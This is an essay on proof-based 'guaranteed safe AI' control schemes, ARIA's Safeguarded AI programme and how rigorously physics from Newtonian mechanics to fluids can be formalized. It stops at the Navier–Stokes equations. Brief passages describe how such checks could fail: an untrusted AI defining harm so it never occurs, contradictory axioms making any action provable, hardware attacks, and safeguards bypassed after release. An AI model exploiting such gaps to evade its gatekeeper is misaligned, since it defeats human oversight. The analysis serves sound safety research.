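# How Much of Physics Can Be Formalized Rigorously Enough for Machine-Checked AI Safety Proofs

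## What a machine-checked safety proof needs from physics

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for controlling AI systems by mathematical proof. In the simplest version, an AI may take an action only if it supplies a proof that the action will not cause some specified harm, and a separate program has checked the proof. Because harm happens in the physical world, the proof has to start from a mathematical description of that world. Some physical theories already provide a rigorous description, but others rely on methods that nobody has made rigorous, or on mathematical objects that nobody has proved to exist, even though they predict experiments very accurately. How widely the proposals can be applied depends partly on which theories are rigorous.

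*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the term "guaranteed safe AI", argues for proof because tests can find failures but cannot show that none remain. It points out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, yet users got around its safeguards within a day.

Suppose that an AI runs a chemical plant and proposes to heat a sealed tank. It submits the command with a proof that the pressure in the tank will stay below 10 bar for the next hour. A checker, far smaller and simpler than the AI, sends the command to the heater only if every step of the proof follows, so nobody has to trust the AI or understand how it found the proof.

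The arrangement works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the example of a checker for the formal language Metamath that takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. People can inspect a program that short thoroughly, and if it is correct, it will not accept a false theorem, however intelligent the system that wrote the proof. The idea goes back to George Necula's 1998 thesis on proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. The attempt to extend the idea from programs to their effects on the world is new.

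### The three parts and the target theorem

Dalrymple and colleagues divide the work among three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions change the world. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, in the terms of that model. A verifier establishes how well the AI meets the specification relative to the model. Without a world model, one can still prove things about the AI's outputs, for instance that it never sets the heater above a certain power, but proving that the tank does not burst requires physics.

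In the paper's formal version, a world model is a function that takes a state of the world and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what comes next. A single distribution is enough when the odds of each event are known. The model needs a set because there are events nobody can give odds for, such as which button a human operator will press and when. For these, the model lists every possible behaviour, and the proof has to hold for each one.

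Chaining the steps together gives whole trajectories, that is, histories of the system over time. Let M(s, a) be the set of probability distributions over trajectories that the model M allows when the world starts in state s and the AI takes action a. Let H be the set of harmful trajectories, and S₀ the set of starting states compatible with what the sensors read. The theorem that the AI has to prove is then

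∀ s ∈ S₀, ∀ P ∈ M(s, a): P(H) ≤ ε.

In other words, the probability of harm is at most ε from every possible starting state of the plant, however the unpredictable parts of the world behave. For the tank, H contains every trajectory on which the pressure exceeds 10 bar within the hour. If the model involves no chance and ε is zero, the theorem reduces to the statement that no trajectory from S₀ enters the harmful region.

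Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from Level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10, with a guaranteed bound and a proof short enough for people to read. A theorem of the form above is at Level 9. They set the threshold for a strong guarantee at Level 8, where the verifier checks only some of the possible states but there is a known limit on how much it has missed.

### Where fundamental physics enters

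The paper also ranks world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The list below gives the ranking and what each level requires of physics.

| Level | World model | Requirement on physics |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the system's design | None stated |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Whatever regularities the training captured |
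| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people wrote | Published scientific models, as a test |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have audited in full | Expert judgement that the model fits |
| 4 | Models "formally verified as sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws" | The laws in formal language, and a proof connecting them to the model |
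| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | None |

Level 5 is the highest level, but it is little help with the tank because it covers all possible worlds, including ones where tanks burst for no reason. Fundamental physics enters at Level 4.

A sound abstraction is a simpler model proved to allow every behaviour that the detailed model allows. For example, the detailed model of the tank might track the position and velocity of every gas molecule, while the abstract model tracks only a pressure range, say 7 to 8 bar. The abstraction is sound if, from any starting state, the abstract model's predictions for one second later always include the pressure that the molecules produce. A proof of safety in the abstract model then also holds for the detailed model. The converse does not hold, because a crude abstraction may allow bursts that the molecules would never produce. The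 checker would then reject some safe actions, which reduces performance but not safety.

Dalrymple and colleagues call deriving world models from the basic laws "very ambitious". They accept that physics is unfinished but hold that its best theories are accurate wherever today's AI systems operate, and they would add to the specification a requirement that the AI never move the system outside that domain. The main obstacle they name is the amount of computation needed to produce and verify such models. They suggest building the models in layers, as science treats fluids as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. But before that computation can begin, somebody has to write down the basic laws in a form from which a proof can start and prove that each layer follows from the one beneath.

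Engineers mostly don't derive their models from fundamental law. They write equations for an aircraft by hand, check them against flight data and use them to prove things about the controller. The paper places hand-built models at Level 4 or 5, which seems too high by its own definitions. An audited set of flight equations looks like Level 3 unless someone derives them from fundamental law. Level 3 may well be good enough. One system can also mix levels, with strong models for the machinery and weak ones for the people around it.

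The authors address the worry that the world is too complex for any adequate model by arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each of n steps, a policy proved safe in the model stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. This is correct, but the bound can weaken quickly. With an error probability of one in a million per step and steps of a millisecond, it falls to about 37% in just under 17 minutes. They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must be operating in a world that can be modeled accurately. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs a model good enough for only one plan, whereas a safety proof needs one that covers everything that could go wrong.

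### Harm made physically impossible

Tegmark and Omohundro make a stronger claim. In his December 2023 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described the goal as harm "being impossible according to the laws of physics" (Tegmark, 2023). They argue that people should build safeguards from physical law and mathematical proof, because a superintelligent machine may outwit any human guard but cannot break a law of nature or prove a falsehood.

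The proposal puts the checker inside the hardware. Graphics processors, DNA synthesisers and drones would each require a proof of compliance before acting, under a "provable contract". In the two authors' example, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus. The design software would not release the design without a proof that it was safe for humans, the processors would not run uncertified programs, the synthesiser would not make the DNA, and the drones would not take off to spread it. The programs in charge would not be neural networks, which the authors think are too messy to verify. Instead, AI would discover the algorithms, and other tools would turn them into ordinary code with proofs attached. Tegmark demonstrated this with a small neural network trained to add binary numbers. An automated tool extracted a Python program from the network, and his group then proved in the verification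 language Dafny that the program adds all numbers correctly. Addition involves no physics, so the demonstration is relevant only to the software half of the plan.

The physical half is harder to defend as stated. A theorem can show that harm is impossible in every world that obeys certain equations, but it doesn't show that the actual device obeys them, and attackers have exploited this gap. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that some formally verified systems have been broken by attacks on the physical properties of their hardware. They cite Rowhammer, in which a program reads one row of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. The proofs about the software were sound, but they assumed that memory stores bits perfectly and left out the charge leakage that flips them.

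Quantum mechanics and statistical mechanics assign tiny but nonzero probabilities to many unwelcome events, so a theorem would usually have to bound the probability of such an event by some small ε rather than prove it impossible. Tegmark and Omohundro write that standard set theory can encode all of mainstream physics. It can encode any theory whose objects someone has defined, but for parts of physics nobody has yet defined the objects.

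### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds speculative research, has committed £59 million to a programme to test the idea. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan. Frontier AI would help to build a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an AI agent act only with a checked certificate of safety. A typical specification would limit the probability that someone is harmed who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. One track would create the modelling language and proof checker, another would train AI systems to write models and proofs, and a third would apply the result in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid. Dalrymple hoped that success would persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only inside such systems.

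For world models the plan aimed at Levels 2 to 4. It also steered towards manageable science: a suitable application should have a solid scientific consensus behind it and should not be "swamped by sensitivity to initial conditions". (The list of candidates nonetheless included weather prediction, the textbook case of such sensitivity.)

Much of this has changed. In a November 2025 interview published by ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said he had cancelled the machine-learning track because general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the needed skills without a dedicated team. He has since become technical adviser, and Nora Ammann now directs the programme. In the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann moved the £18 million meant for machine learning into tools and judged timely international agreement on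 a gatekeeper to be less likely than before. According to the programme's page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA dropped the planned second round of projects on physical control systems and turned to cybersecurity.

In autumn 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed active and closed theory projects and a rolling call for cybersecurity work. Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*, put the awards at £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. Energy, transport and medical devices remain later ambitions, but for now the programme will mostly test proofs about software, which need far less physics than proofs about power grids. ARIA attributes this focus to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, and does not report that any team failed because of the physics.

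### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is software that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and assumptions. The main example here is Lean, and *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) explains how it works. Lean treats every proposition as a type, roughly in the sense that a programming language has types for whole numbers and text, and treats a proof of the proposition as an object of that type. A small core program, the kernel, checks a proof by checking that the object has the right type. Commands called tactics help a person or an AI construct the object, and the kernel checks it the same way wherever it came from.

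Consider a particle moving along a line, defined as a bundle of a mass, a velocity and a proof that the mass is greater than zero. Its kinetic energy is defined as ½mv². This can be proved never to be negative, because the mass is positive by assumption and the square of a real number cannot be negative, so their product cannot be either. Anyone who constructs a particle in this system must supply the proof about its mass, so the assumption remains part of the particle wherever it is used.

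Krippendorf and colleagues distinguish three questions about such a result, and Lean settles only whether the proof establishes the formal statement. Confidence on that question can be very high, but the remaining worries are unfinished steps, extra axioms, and software bugs, which independent checkers can help catch. Users can declare axioms that Lean then accepts without proof. If the added axioms contradict one another, everything becomes provable, including the safety of every action, so a gatekeeper would have to fix the permitted axioms in advance.

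Lean cannot check whether the statement expresses the intended physics. If the definition of kinetic energy omitted the ½, Lean would still accept the theorem, because mv² is never negative either. A formal statement is *faithful* if it expresses what its informal original was meant to express. No program can certify faithfulness outright, because one side of the comparison is informal. People can review the definitions, or prove enough known consequences from them that a mistake would probably show. The danger is greater for AI safety than for ordinary physics, because an untrusted AI that wrote both the definitions and the proof could define harm so that it never occurs. Ammann's thesis makes the related point that, as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

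The physics must also describe the world. The formula ½mv² gives the kinetic energy of a thrown ball very accurately, but for an electron at nine-tenths of the speed of light it gives less than a third of the true value. The proof is still valid and the definition still faithfully expresses Newton's mechanics, but Newton's mechanics is the wrong theory for that electron. Only experiment, along with judgement about where a theory applies, can settle whether the physics is right.

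### Four questions for a physical theory

Krippendorf and colleagues stress that a formal argument can start wherever its author likes, for example with the equations for gas in a tank, and prove what follows if those equations hold. A safety proof therefore doesn't need a single set of axioms for all of physics. The value of such a conditional theorem depends on the theory that supplies its assumptions, and four questions help to determine that value.

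A machine-checked safety proof needs a physical theory whose objects are precisely defined. Lean rejects any statement that contains an undefined term, and physicists often calculate successfully with expressions that nobody has defined exactly. Listing the properties an object should have only partly solves this, because there may be no object that has them all. A theorem about every object of a certain kind is automatically true if no such object exists. An AI could then prove a tank safe in every world that obeys the listed laws, and Lean would accept the proof only because no world obeys them. An existence theorem rules this out by showing that at least one object has all the listed properties.

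A safety proof depends on whether the theory's equations are well-posed, meaning that their solutions exist, are unique and change only a little when the starting data change a little. If solutions exist only up to some moment, the proof covers nothing after it. If several solutions start from the same state, the proof has to cover all of them. And since sensors are never exact, the proof needs a limit on how far small errors grow, because without one a gauge reading guarantees nothing about the pressure in the tank an hour later. If an error in the starting pressure can grow at most fiftyfold in an hour, a sensor accurate to 0.01 bar leaves an uncertainty of at most 0.5 bar at the end, which a plant can tolerate.

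If someone has derived a theory from a deeper one with error bounds, a safety proof in the simpler theory can also establish safety under the deeper one. Let x(t) be the pressure according to the deeper theory and y(t) the pressure according to the simpler one. If the two provably differ by at most η throughout the hour, then showing that y(t) stays below 10 − η is enough to show that x(t) stays below 10. Many derivations in mathematical physics prove only that the difference shrinks to zero as the number of molecules goes to infinity. They don't bound it for the finite number in a real tank. A theory with no such derivation can still support a conditional theorem, but the only evidence for the theory's accuracy is then experimental.

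The theory also needs to be available in a proof assistant. A theory may be flawless on paper even though nobody has translated its definitions and main theorems into Lean or a similar language. Each safety proof would then have to begin by building that foundation. Shared libraries such as Physlib, which collects formal physics in Lean, are meant to spread this work across projects, and AI is reducing the effort it takes. Humans or machines can fill this kind of gap by doing the translation, whereas a gap under the other three headings can be an open problem in mathematics.

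## Existence theorems for mechanics, electromagnetism, quantum mechanics and general relativity

Newtonian mechanics, electromagnetism, the quantum mechanics of a fixed number of particles, and general relativity have the firmest foundations in physics. Mathematicians have precisely defined the objects in these theories and proved that the equations have solutions under stated hypotheses. Each theory breaks down in some cases outside those hypotheses. Most of these breakdowns come from treating bodies as points or letting matter become infinitely dense, so they seldom affect a proof about a machine. The main exceptions are simplified models of friction and switching, and experiments with very strong electromagnetic fields.

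### Newtonian mechanics

Let x be the list of all positions and velocities in a mechanical system. Newton's second law then takes the form x′ = f(t, x), where f gives the rate at which each entry changes. The basic existence result is the Picard–Lindelöf theorem. It requires f to be continuous in t and *Lipschitz* in x, which means that some constant K satisfies

|f(t, x) − f(t, y)| ≤ K |x − y|

for all states x and y near the starting state. Under that condition exactly one solution leaves the starting state, at least for a short time. The proof turns the equation into x(t) = x(0) + ∫ f(s, x(s)) ds, with the integral running from 0 to t, puts a guess for x into the right-hand side, takes the result as the next guess, and repeats. Over a time of 1/(2K) or less, each round at least halves the gap between any two guesses, so they all converge on one solution.

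Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, contains a checked version, the *Picard-Lindelöf (Cauchy-Lipschitz) Theorem*, which also specifies how long "a short time" is. If f is Lipschitz within a distance a of the starting state, and the state changes no faster than L there, the solution lasts at least a/L, the least time in which it could reach the edge. One can then apply the theorem again from the state reached. The solution ends only if the state grows without bound or reaches a place where the hypotheses fail. This helps with safety proofs, because a proof that the state stays well inside a bounded region where f is Lipschitz also proves that the solution lasts the full hour.

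The Lipschitz constant K also limits how fast errors grow. By Grönwall's inequality, two solutions that start a distance d apart are at most d·e^(Kt) apart at time t, so the equations are well-posed (though in chaotic systems this bound soon becomes too large to be useful). Immler's *Ordinary Differential Equations* (2026) proves existence, uniqueness and continuous dependence on the starting state in Isabelle, another proof assistant, and supplies algorithms that compute guaranteed enclosures of solutions. In Lean, Yin and Kudryashov's *Integral Curves and Flows on Banach Manifolds in Lean* (2026) extends existence and uniqueness to curved spaces, such as the set of all orientations of a satellite. The libraries therefore already contain the basic theorems for systems described by a finite list of numbers, but fluids and other continuous media need separate ones.

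### Norton's dome

If f is continuous but not Lipschitz, a solution still exists, but there may be many. The philosopher of science John Norton took a textbook equation with this defect and looked for a physical system that obeys it. The result, which Norton (2008), in *The Dome*, defends against a series of objections, is a point mass sliding without friction on a dome. At a distance r from the apex, measured along the surface, the dome has dropped by h = (2/3g) r^(3/2), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The force along the slope, per unit mass, is g times dh/dr, which is √r. The equation of motion is therefore

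r″ = √r.

If the mass starts at rest at the apex, one solution is r = 0 for all time. But for any time T there is another solution, in which the mass rests until T and then moves according to r = (t − T)⁴/144. The second derivative of this expression is (t − T)²/12, which equals √r, as the equation of motion requires. So the mass may sit still for any length of time and then slide off in any direction, with nothing to set it going. Norton's explanation is that "it did because it could", and Newton's laws don't give a probability for each T. Picard–Lindelöf does not apply because the ratio of √r to r is 1/√r, which no constant K bounds as r approaches zero.

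Norton accepts that nobody could build the dome. It needs a perfectly rigid, frictionless surface with infinite curvature at the apex, and a point mass exactly at rest in exactly the right place, which quantum mechanics rules out. But his claim is about what Newton's laws imply, and textbooks use idealizations just as drastic. He seems right about this, and a proof assistant checks only what follows from the stated laws. Lean would not accept a proof that the mass stays put, because the model also allows it to move.

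Real bodies have a size, which is enough to restore uniqueness. Chen and Kuo (2026), in *Finite Bodies on Norton's Dome*, replaced the point with a ball of radius ρ. The centre of the ball follows a gentler curve than the surface does. When the centre has moved a small distance q, it has dropped by only about q²/(2ρ). Its acceleration is at most (g/ρ)q, which satisfies the Lipschitz condition, so the only solution is for the ball to stay at rest. Chen and Kuo also computed how long the body would take to leave the apex. For a point mass, this time is an integral of r^(−3/4), which is finite, but for the ball the integrand behaves like 1/r, so the time is infinite. They extended the result to any body without stored energy whose centre of mass cannot come closer to the apex than it was at the start.

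The ball is still unstable. If it has a radius of one centimetre, a tiny displacement near the apex grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.03 seconds. Uniqueness is no longer in doubt, so the question for a real device is how accurately the sensors can locate the ball.

Violations of the Lipschitz condition are much more common in ordinary engineering models than in exotic examples like the dome. In the usual model of dry friction, the force on a sliding part jumps to the opposite direction when the part reverses. A thermostat on the chemical tank makes the heating power jump between on and off. Picard–Lindelöf does not apply at such a jump. Other theorems cover many of these systems, but whoever writes the proof has to invoke them explicitly or show that every solution the model allows is safe. The set-valued world models that Dalrymple and colleagues propose allow the second approach.

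### Collisions and escape to infinity

Gravity between point masses causes a different failure, because the force grows without limit as two of them approach each other. In 1895 Paul Painlevé proved that a solution for n gravitating points can end only if the smallest distance between any two of them shrinks to zero. Saari and Xia explain the argument in *Off to Infinity in Finite Time*. Suppose that all the distances are at least d at some moment. The forces are then bounded, and conservation of energy bounds the speeds, so the existence theorem extends the solution by an amount of time that depends only on d and the total energy. If such moments occurred arbitrarily close to the supposed end, the extension would run past it. A proof that satellites keep a minimum separation therefore also proves that their orbits exist.

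The Finnish mathematician Karl Sundman showed that one can continue a solution through a collision of two bodies, much as if they had bounced. Solutions generally cannot be continued through a triple collision, but, as *An introduction to the classical three-body problem* (2019) recounts, Sundman proved that three bodies can all meet at once only if their total angular momentum is zero.

Painlevé wondered whether a solution could end without any collision. With three bodies it cannot. In 1908 Hugo von Zeipel proved that such an ending would require the bodies to spread infinitely far apart in a finite time, which seemed so absurd that interest faded for half a century. In 1992 Zhihong Xia constructed an example with five bodies. Two pairs orbit in parallel planes, and the fifth body moves back and forth between them along the line through their centres. Each pair's orbits are so elongated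 that its two members periodically almost touch. The fifth body crosses the pair's plane just before they do, and the pair, now nearly a single point, pulls it back with enormous force. It leaves faster than it arrived, and the same happens at the other pair. The trips shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, while the pairs recede to infinity. The energy comes from the pairs, because two point masses release an unlimited amount as they draw closer. *Noncollision Singularities in a Planar Four-body Problem* (2014) gives an example with four bodies in a plane.

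Saari (1973), in *Improbability of Collisions in Newtonian Gravitational Systems. II*, proved that the starting states that lead to a collision have measure zero, so a state drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of leading to one. He later proved the same for four-body singularities without collision. Whether it also holds for five or more bodies is the first of fifteen problems in mathematical physics that Barry Simon listed in 1984, and it was still open in September 2026. Quaschner (2026), in *A general improbability result for non-collision singularities*, settled the case in which the bodies split into groups and only groups of exactly four fly apart in this way, along different directions.

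A measure-zero result helps bound a probability, but a gatekeeper needs a theorem that holds for every starting state in S₀, including the rare ones. Near misses, where the forces are very large but finite, do not have measure zero. None of this endangers actual spacecraft, because they touch long before the forces become infinite, and under relativity nothing can reach infinity in finite time. The practical lesson is to treat contact as a separate event with its own model.

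### Electromagnetism

Maxwell's equations determine the electric and magnetic fields that charges and currents produce. The equations are well-posed, even for point charges, if one specifies the motion of the charges in advance and the total charge is conserved. If one specifies the fields instead, the Lorentz force law gives each charge exactly one path. Gralla, Harte and Wald (2009) state both facts in *A Rigorous Derivation of Electromagnetic Self-force* before considering what happens when one tries to solve for the fields and the motion together. *Against Fields* (2018) attributes the practical success of electrodynamics to physicists generally solving for the fields and the motion separately.

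The combined problem fails because the field of a point charge is infinite at the charge's own position, which leaves the force of the charge on itself undefined. The field's total energy is also infinite. The field at distance r has strength q/r², and its energy per unit volume is proportional to the square of that strength, so the energy outside a sphere of radius R is q²/(2R), which grows without bound as R shrinks to zero. For an electron, this energy already equals the rest energy, mc², when R is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres, roughly the size of a proton.

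Physicists traditionally absorb the infinite part into the mass of the particle. That leaves a finite self-force, and at low speeds the equation of motion becomes

m a = F + (2q²/3c³) a′,

where F is the external force and a′ is the rate of change of the acceleration. If F is zero, the particle can coast, but it can also accelerate as a = a₀e^(t/τ), where τ is about 6 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds for an electron. In these *runaway solutions* a particle that nothing is pushing heads for the speed of light. They are not exceptional either. The equation requires an initial acceleration as well as a position and velocity, and Deckert and Hartenstein (2016), in *On the initial value formulation of classical electrodynamics*, note that almost every choice leads to a runaway. The physicist Paul Dirac added a rule that discards the runaways, at the price of particles that respond to forces before the forces act.

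Gralla and colleagues, who call the equation "disastrously pathological", started from a small extended body instead. They let its size, charge and mass shrink to zero together, so that its self-energy vanishes too. They proved that the body's path in this limit obeys the Lorentz force law, and that the self-force appears as the first correction. The acceleration in the correction is the one that the external force alone would produce, and one may therefore replace a′ by F′/m:

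m a = F + (2q²/3mc³) F′.

This equation needs only an initial position and velocity, and it has no runaway solutions. Gralla and colleagues proved that the correction is right to first order. They argued, but did not prove, that the new equation stays accurate over long times.

One can also give each charge a fixed, smooth shape. Deckert and Hartenstein report that mathematicians have proved the full system well-posed for such charges, so a formal proof could start there. But a perfectly rigid body contradicts relativity. For point charges, Deckert and Hartenstein found a further obstacle that remains even without the self-force. Suppose a charge is moving at the start, but the initial field is the one it would have if it had always been at rest. The mismatch spreads outward at the speed of light as a shell on which the field is singular, and any other charge must eventually cross it. In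 2016 they described a general existence proof for point charges as an open problem. One can instead alter Maxwell's equations at very short distances. McGuigan (2025), in *Radiation-Reaction on the Straight-Line Motion of a Point Charge*, studied a modified theory in which the self-force is finite and showed that certain approximate motions are accurate for short times. The modification introduces a new length as a constant of nature.

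Motors, circuits and antennas are unaffected, since engineers model them with spread-out charges and currents. According to *Macroscopic Classical and Quantum Models of Inverse Compton Scattering* (2026), the self-force was negligible until experiments reached high energies and strong fields. A safety proof for a particle accelerator or a very intense laser might have to include the self-force, and could use the runaway-free equation with an allowance for its error. That equation is the wrong starting point if quantum effects on the radiation matter.

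### Quantum mechanics

In quantum mechanics the state of a system is a wavefunction ψ, which changes according to Schrödinger's equation, iħ ∂ψ/∂t = Hψ. Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and H, the Hamiltonian, is the operator that represents the total energy. Whether the equation has a unique solution depends on whether H is *self-adjoint*.

A finite matrix H is self-adjoint if it equals its conjugate transpose. For a particle in space, H involves derivatives, and its definition must also specify its *domain*, the set of wavefunctions on which it acts. H is symmetric if ⟨φ, Hψ⟩ = ⟨Hφ, ψ⟩ for all φ and ψ in the domain, where the brackets denote the inner product. It is self-adjoint if, in addition, the domain contains every φ for which some χ satisfies ⟨φ, Hψ⟩ = ⟨χ, ψ⟩ for all ψ in the domain.

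A particle in a box shows why H must be self-adjoint and not just symmetric. If the domain contains only wavefunctions that vanish near the walls, H is symmetric but not self-adjoint, and nothing determines what a wave does when it reaches a wall. It might bounce back, or it might leave on the right and re-enter on the left, as if the box were a ring. Each possibility corresponds to a different self-adjoint Hamiltonian with a larger domain, and each gives a different future. As with Norton's dome, the equation alone doesn't determine the outcome, but here adding a boundary condition does.

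When H is self-adjoint, the spectral theorem splits any wavefunction into components of definite energy. A component of energy E rotates by the phase e^(−iEt/ħ), and recombining the components gives a solution for all time. This solution is unique because the symmetry of H keeps the distance between any two solutions constant, so two that start out equal remain equal. For the same reason, an error in the initial wavefunction never grows. Conversely, by Stone's theorem, every continuous evolution that preserves the length of wavefunctions and follows the same law at all times comes from exactly one self-adjoint H.

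In 1951 the Japanese mathematician Tosio Kato proved that the Hamiltonian of every atom and molecule is self-adjoint, which *Tosio Kato's Work on Non-Relativistic Quantum Mechanics* (2017) calls his most significant discovery. The electrical energy V becomes infinite wherever two particles meet, just as in Newton's theory, but in quantum mechanics this does no harm. Squeezing a wavefunction into the small region around a collision costs more kinetic energy than the attraction returns. In symbols, if H₀ is the kinetic energy, then for every a > 0, however small, there is a b such that

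‖Vψ‖ ≤ a ‖H₀ψ‖ + b ‖ψ‖.

If a is less than 1, H₀ + V is self-adjoint on the same domain as H₀, by a general theorem of Kato and Franz Rellich. The result covers any finite number of electrons and nuclei and every starting state. It assumes that the particles move much more slowly than light and that none appear or disappear, so it leaves out the quantized electromagnetic field.

### The stability of matter

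Unique evolution doesn't explain why ordinary matter fails to collapse. For that, one needs a limit on how much energy a large number of particles can release. *The Lieb-Thirring inequalities* (2020) gives the result, known as the stability of matter, for N electrons and K nuclei:

E ≥ −C (N + K).

The constant C depends only on the charge of the nuclei. The bound is important because it grows in proportion to the number of particles. If the lowest energy fell faster than that, pushing two lumps of matter together would release energy in proportion to their bulk. The physicist Freeman Dyson showed that this would happen if electrons did not obey the exclusion principle, which prevents two of them from occupying the same state. Without that principle, and when the positive charges can move too, the lowest energy falls at least as fast as −N^(7/5). Under an exact 7/5 law, two equal lumps would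 have about 32 per cent more binding energy together than apart.

Dyson and Andrew Lenard published the first proof of stability in 1967. *The Role of the Exclusion Principle for Atoms to Stars* reports that the proof took some 40 pages of estimates and gave a bound too weak by a factor of about 10¹⁴, and quotes Dyson's description of it as "so complicated and so unilluminating". A bound that weak would allow hydrogen to release over a million times its rest energy, so the theorem, though correct, had no quantitative use. Elliott Lieb and Walter Thirring found a much shorter proof in 1975. Its key step is an inequality showing that the kinetic energy of electrons is at least a constant times the integral of their density to the power 5/3. Compressing the electrons therefore takes more energy than electrical attraction can release. According to *The Energy of Charged Matter*, their constant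 has the correct order of magnitude.

Mathematicians are still looking for the best constants in the Lieb-Thirring inequalities, the family to which this one belongs. *The sharp one-dimensional Lieb-Thirring inequality for the sum of eigenvalues* (2026) settled a long-standing conjecture by proving that the best constant in one dimension is 4/(3√3π) for the exponent that corresponds to the kinetic-energy inequality. Baur (2026) notes in *On the blow-up of the one-particle Lieb-Thirring constant in dimension two* that the two-dimensional constants were still unknown for all exponents between 0 and 3/2 in November 2026. Better constants would tighten the energy bound, but stability does not depend on them.

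For the chemical tank, the theorem gives an upper bound on the energy that any rearrangement of electrons and nuclei could release. The bound is too high to be of much help, because burning hydrogen yields roughly 3 electronvolts per molecule of water, while the total binding energy of the molecule's electrons and nuclei is around 2,000. The theorem does not cover nuclear reactions, because it treats nuclei as indivisible points. It would be better to use measured reaction energies as assumptions in a proof about the tank.

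The hypotheses matter more for heavy elements, whose inner electrons move at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. In the simplest relativistic model, atoms are stable only if the number of protons in the nucleus, divided by about 137, is at most 2/π, which allows up to 87 protons. Uranium has 92, but its atoms evidently don't collapse as the model predicts, so formalizing heavy-element chemistry would require a better model.

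### General relativity

General relativity describes gravity as the curvature of spacetime. Its equations hold in every coordinate system, so one spacetime can appear as infinitely many different-looking solutions, which for decades obscured whether the equations predict anything uniquely. In 1952 the French mathematician Yvonne Choquet-Bruhat got around this by using *wave coordinates*. In these coordinates, as *Gravitational Waves and Their Mathematics* (2017) describes, the equations for empty space become a system of wave equations, a kind that analysts already knew how to prove well-posed.

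The starting data are a three-dimensional space, its geometry, and a quantity K that measures how the space bends within spacetime. These data must satisfy *constraint equations*, much as an initial electric field must match the charges present. Choquet-Bruhat proved that any smooth data satisfying the constraints produce a solution for at least a short time, and that any two solutions with the same data agree near the start, up to a change of coordinates. According to *Yvonne Choquet-Bruhat 1923-2025* (2026), another of her major contributions made it possible to construct a large supply of data that satisfy the constraints. This matters because the theorem would be of little use if hardly any data did.

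In 1969 she and Robert Geroch proved that each set of data has a unique largest solution, the *maximal development*, which contains every other solution in which the initial data determine everything that happens. Their proof used the axiom of choice to show that a largest solution exists without constructing it. *On the Existence of a Maximal Cauchy Development for the Einstein Equations* (2013) replaced this with an explicit construction. Lean accepts the axiom of choice, so a formalization could follow either proof. The data need not be perfectly smooth. *On maximal globally hyperbolic vacuum space-times* (2011) requires only that the geometry of a three-dimensional initial space have three derivatives, in an averaged sense, and that K have two.

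The maximal development may still come to an end. Roger Penrose proved in 1965 that if gravity is strong enough to trap light and matter has non-negative energy density, some light ray ends after a finite distance in an otherwise complete universe. The maximal development may also have an edge beyond which spacetime could continue in more than one way, because uniqueness holds only where the initial data fully determine the solution. If a singularity formed where outside observers could see it, the theory could not predict what comes out of it.

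The *weak cosmic censorship conjecture*, which Penrose proposed in 1969, holds that any singularity formed from generic initial data is hidden by a black hole, and so is never visible, or "naked". The conjecture is limited to generic data because mathematicians have constructed naked singularities with fluids, with a simple form of matter called a scalar field, and even in empty space. In September 2026, *A construction of charged naked singularities for the Einstein–Maxwell-charged scalar field equations* added electrically charged examples. All of these might need perfectly tuned initial data. Demetrios Christodoulou proved that naked singularities exist for scalar fields with spherical symmetry, but that small perturbations destroy them. His proof allows rather rough perturbations, and *Weak cosmic censorship for the circularly symmetric Einstein-scalar field system* (2026) notes that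 the question remains open for smooth ones. The same paper proves a version with smooth perturbations in a model universe with two dimensions of space, and describes the full conjecture as "completely open". Papers from September 2026 still treat it as a conjecture.

Nothing in a laboratory comes near these conditions. One kilogram of matter would form a black hole only if compressed to a radius of about 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, around a trillionth of the size of a proton. Relativity does have milder effects on machines. Clocks on navigation satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day relative to clocks on the ground, and ignoring this would add some 11 kilometres of ranging error per day. A proof about such a system needs only the weak-field corrections to Newton's theory and a bound on the error that remains.

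## Fluids and the proof that their equations can break down

Engineers describe most flows of water, and of air well below the speed of sound, with the incompressible Navier–Stokes equations. Under these equations, some three-dimensional flows that start out smooth reach infinite speed in a finite time, and the equations no longer determine what happens next. AI systems played a large part in proving this in 2026, first for a fluid under an external force and then for one without an external force. No real fluid reaches infinite speed, so the results don't make any machine more dangerous. But a safety proof about a fluid cannot take for granted that the equations have a smooth solution for as long as the proof needs one.

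### The equations and what was known before 2026

Let u(x, t) be the fluid's velocity and p(x, t) its pressure at position x and time t. For a fluid of constant density, the equations are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f,  ∇ · u = 0.

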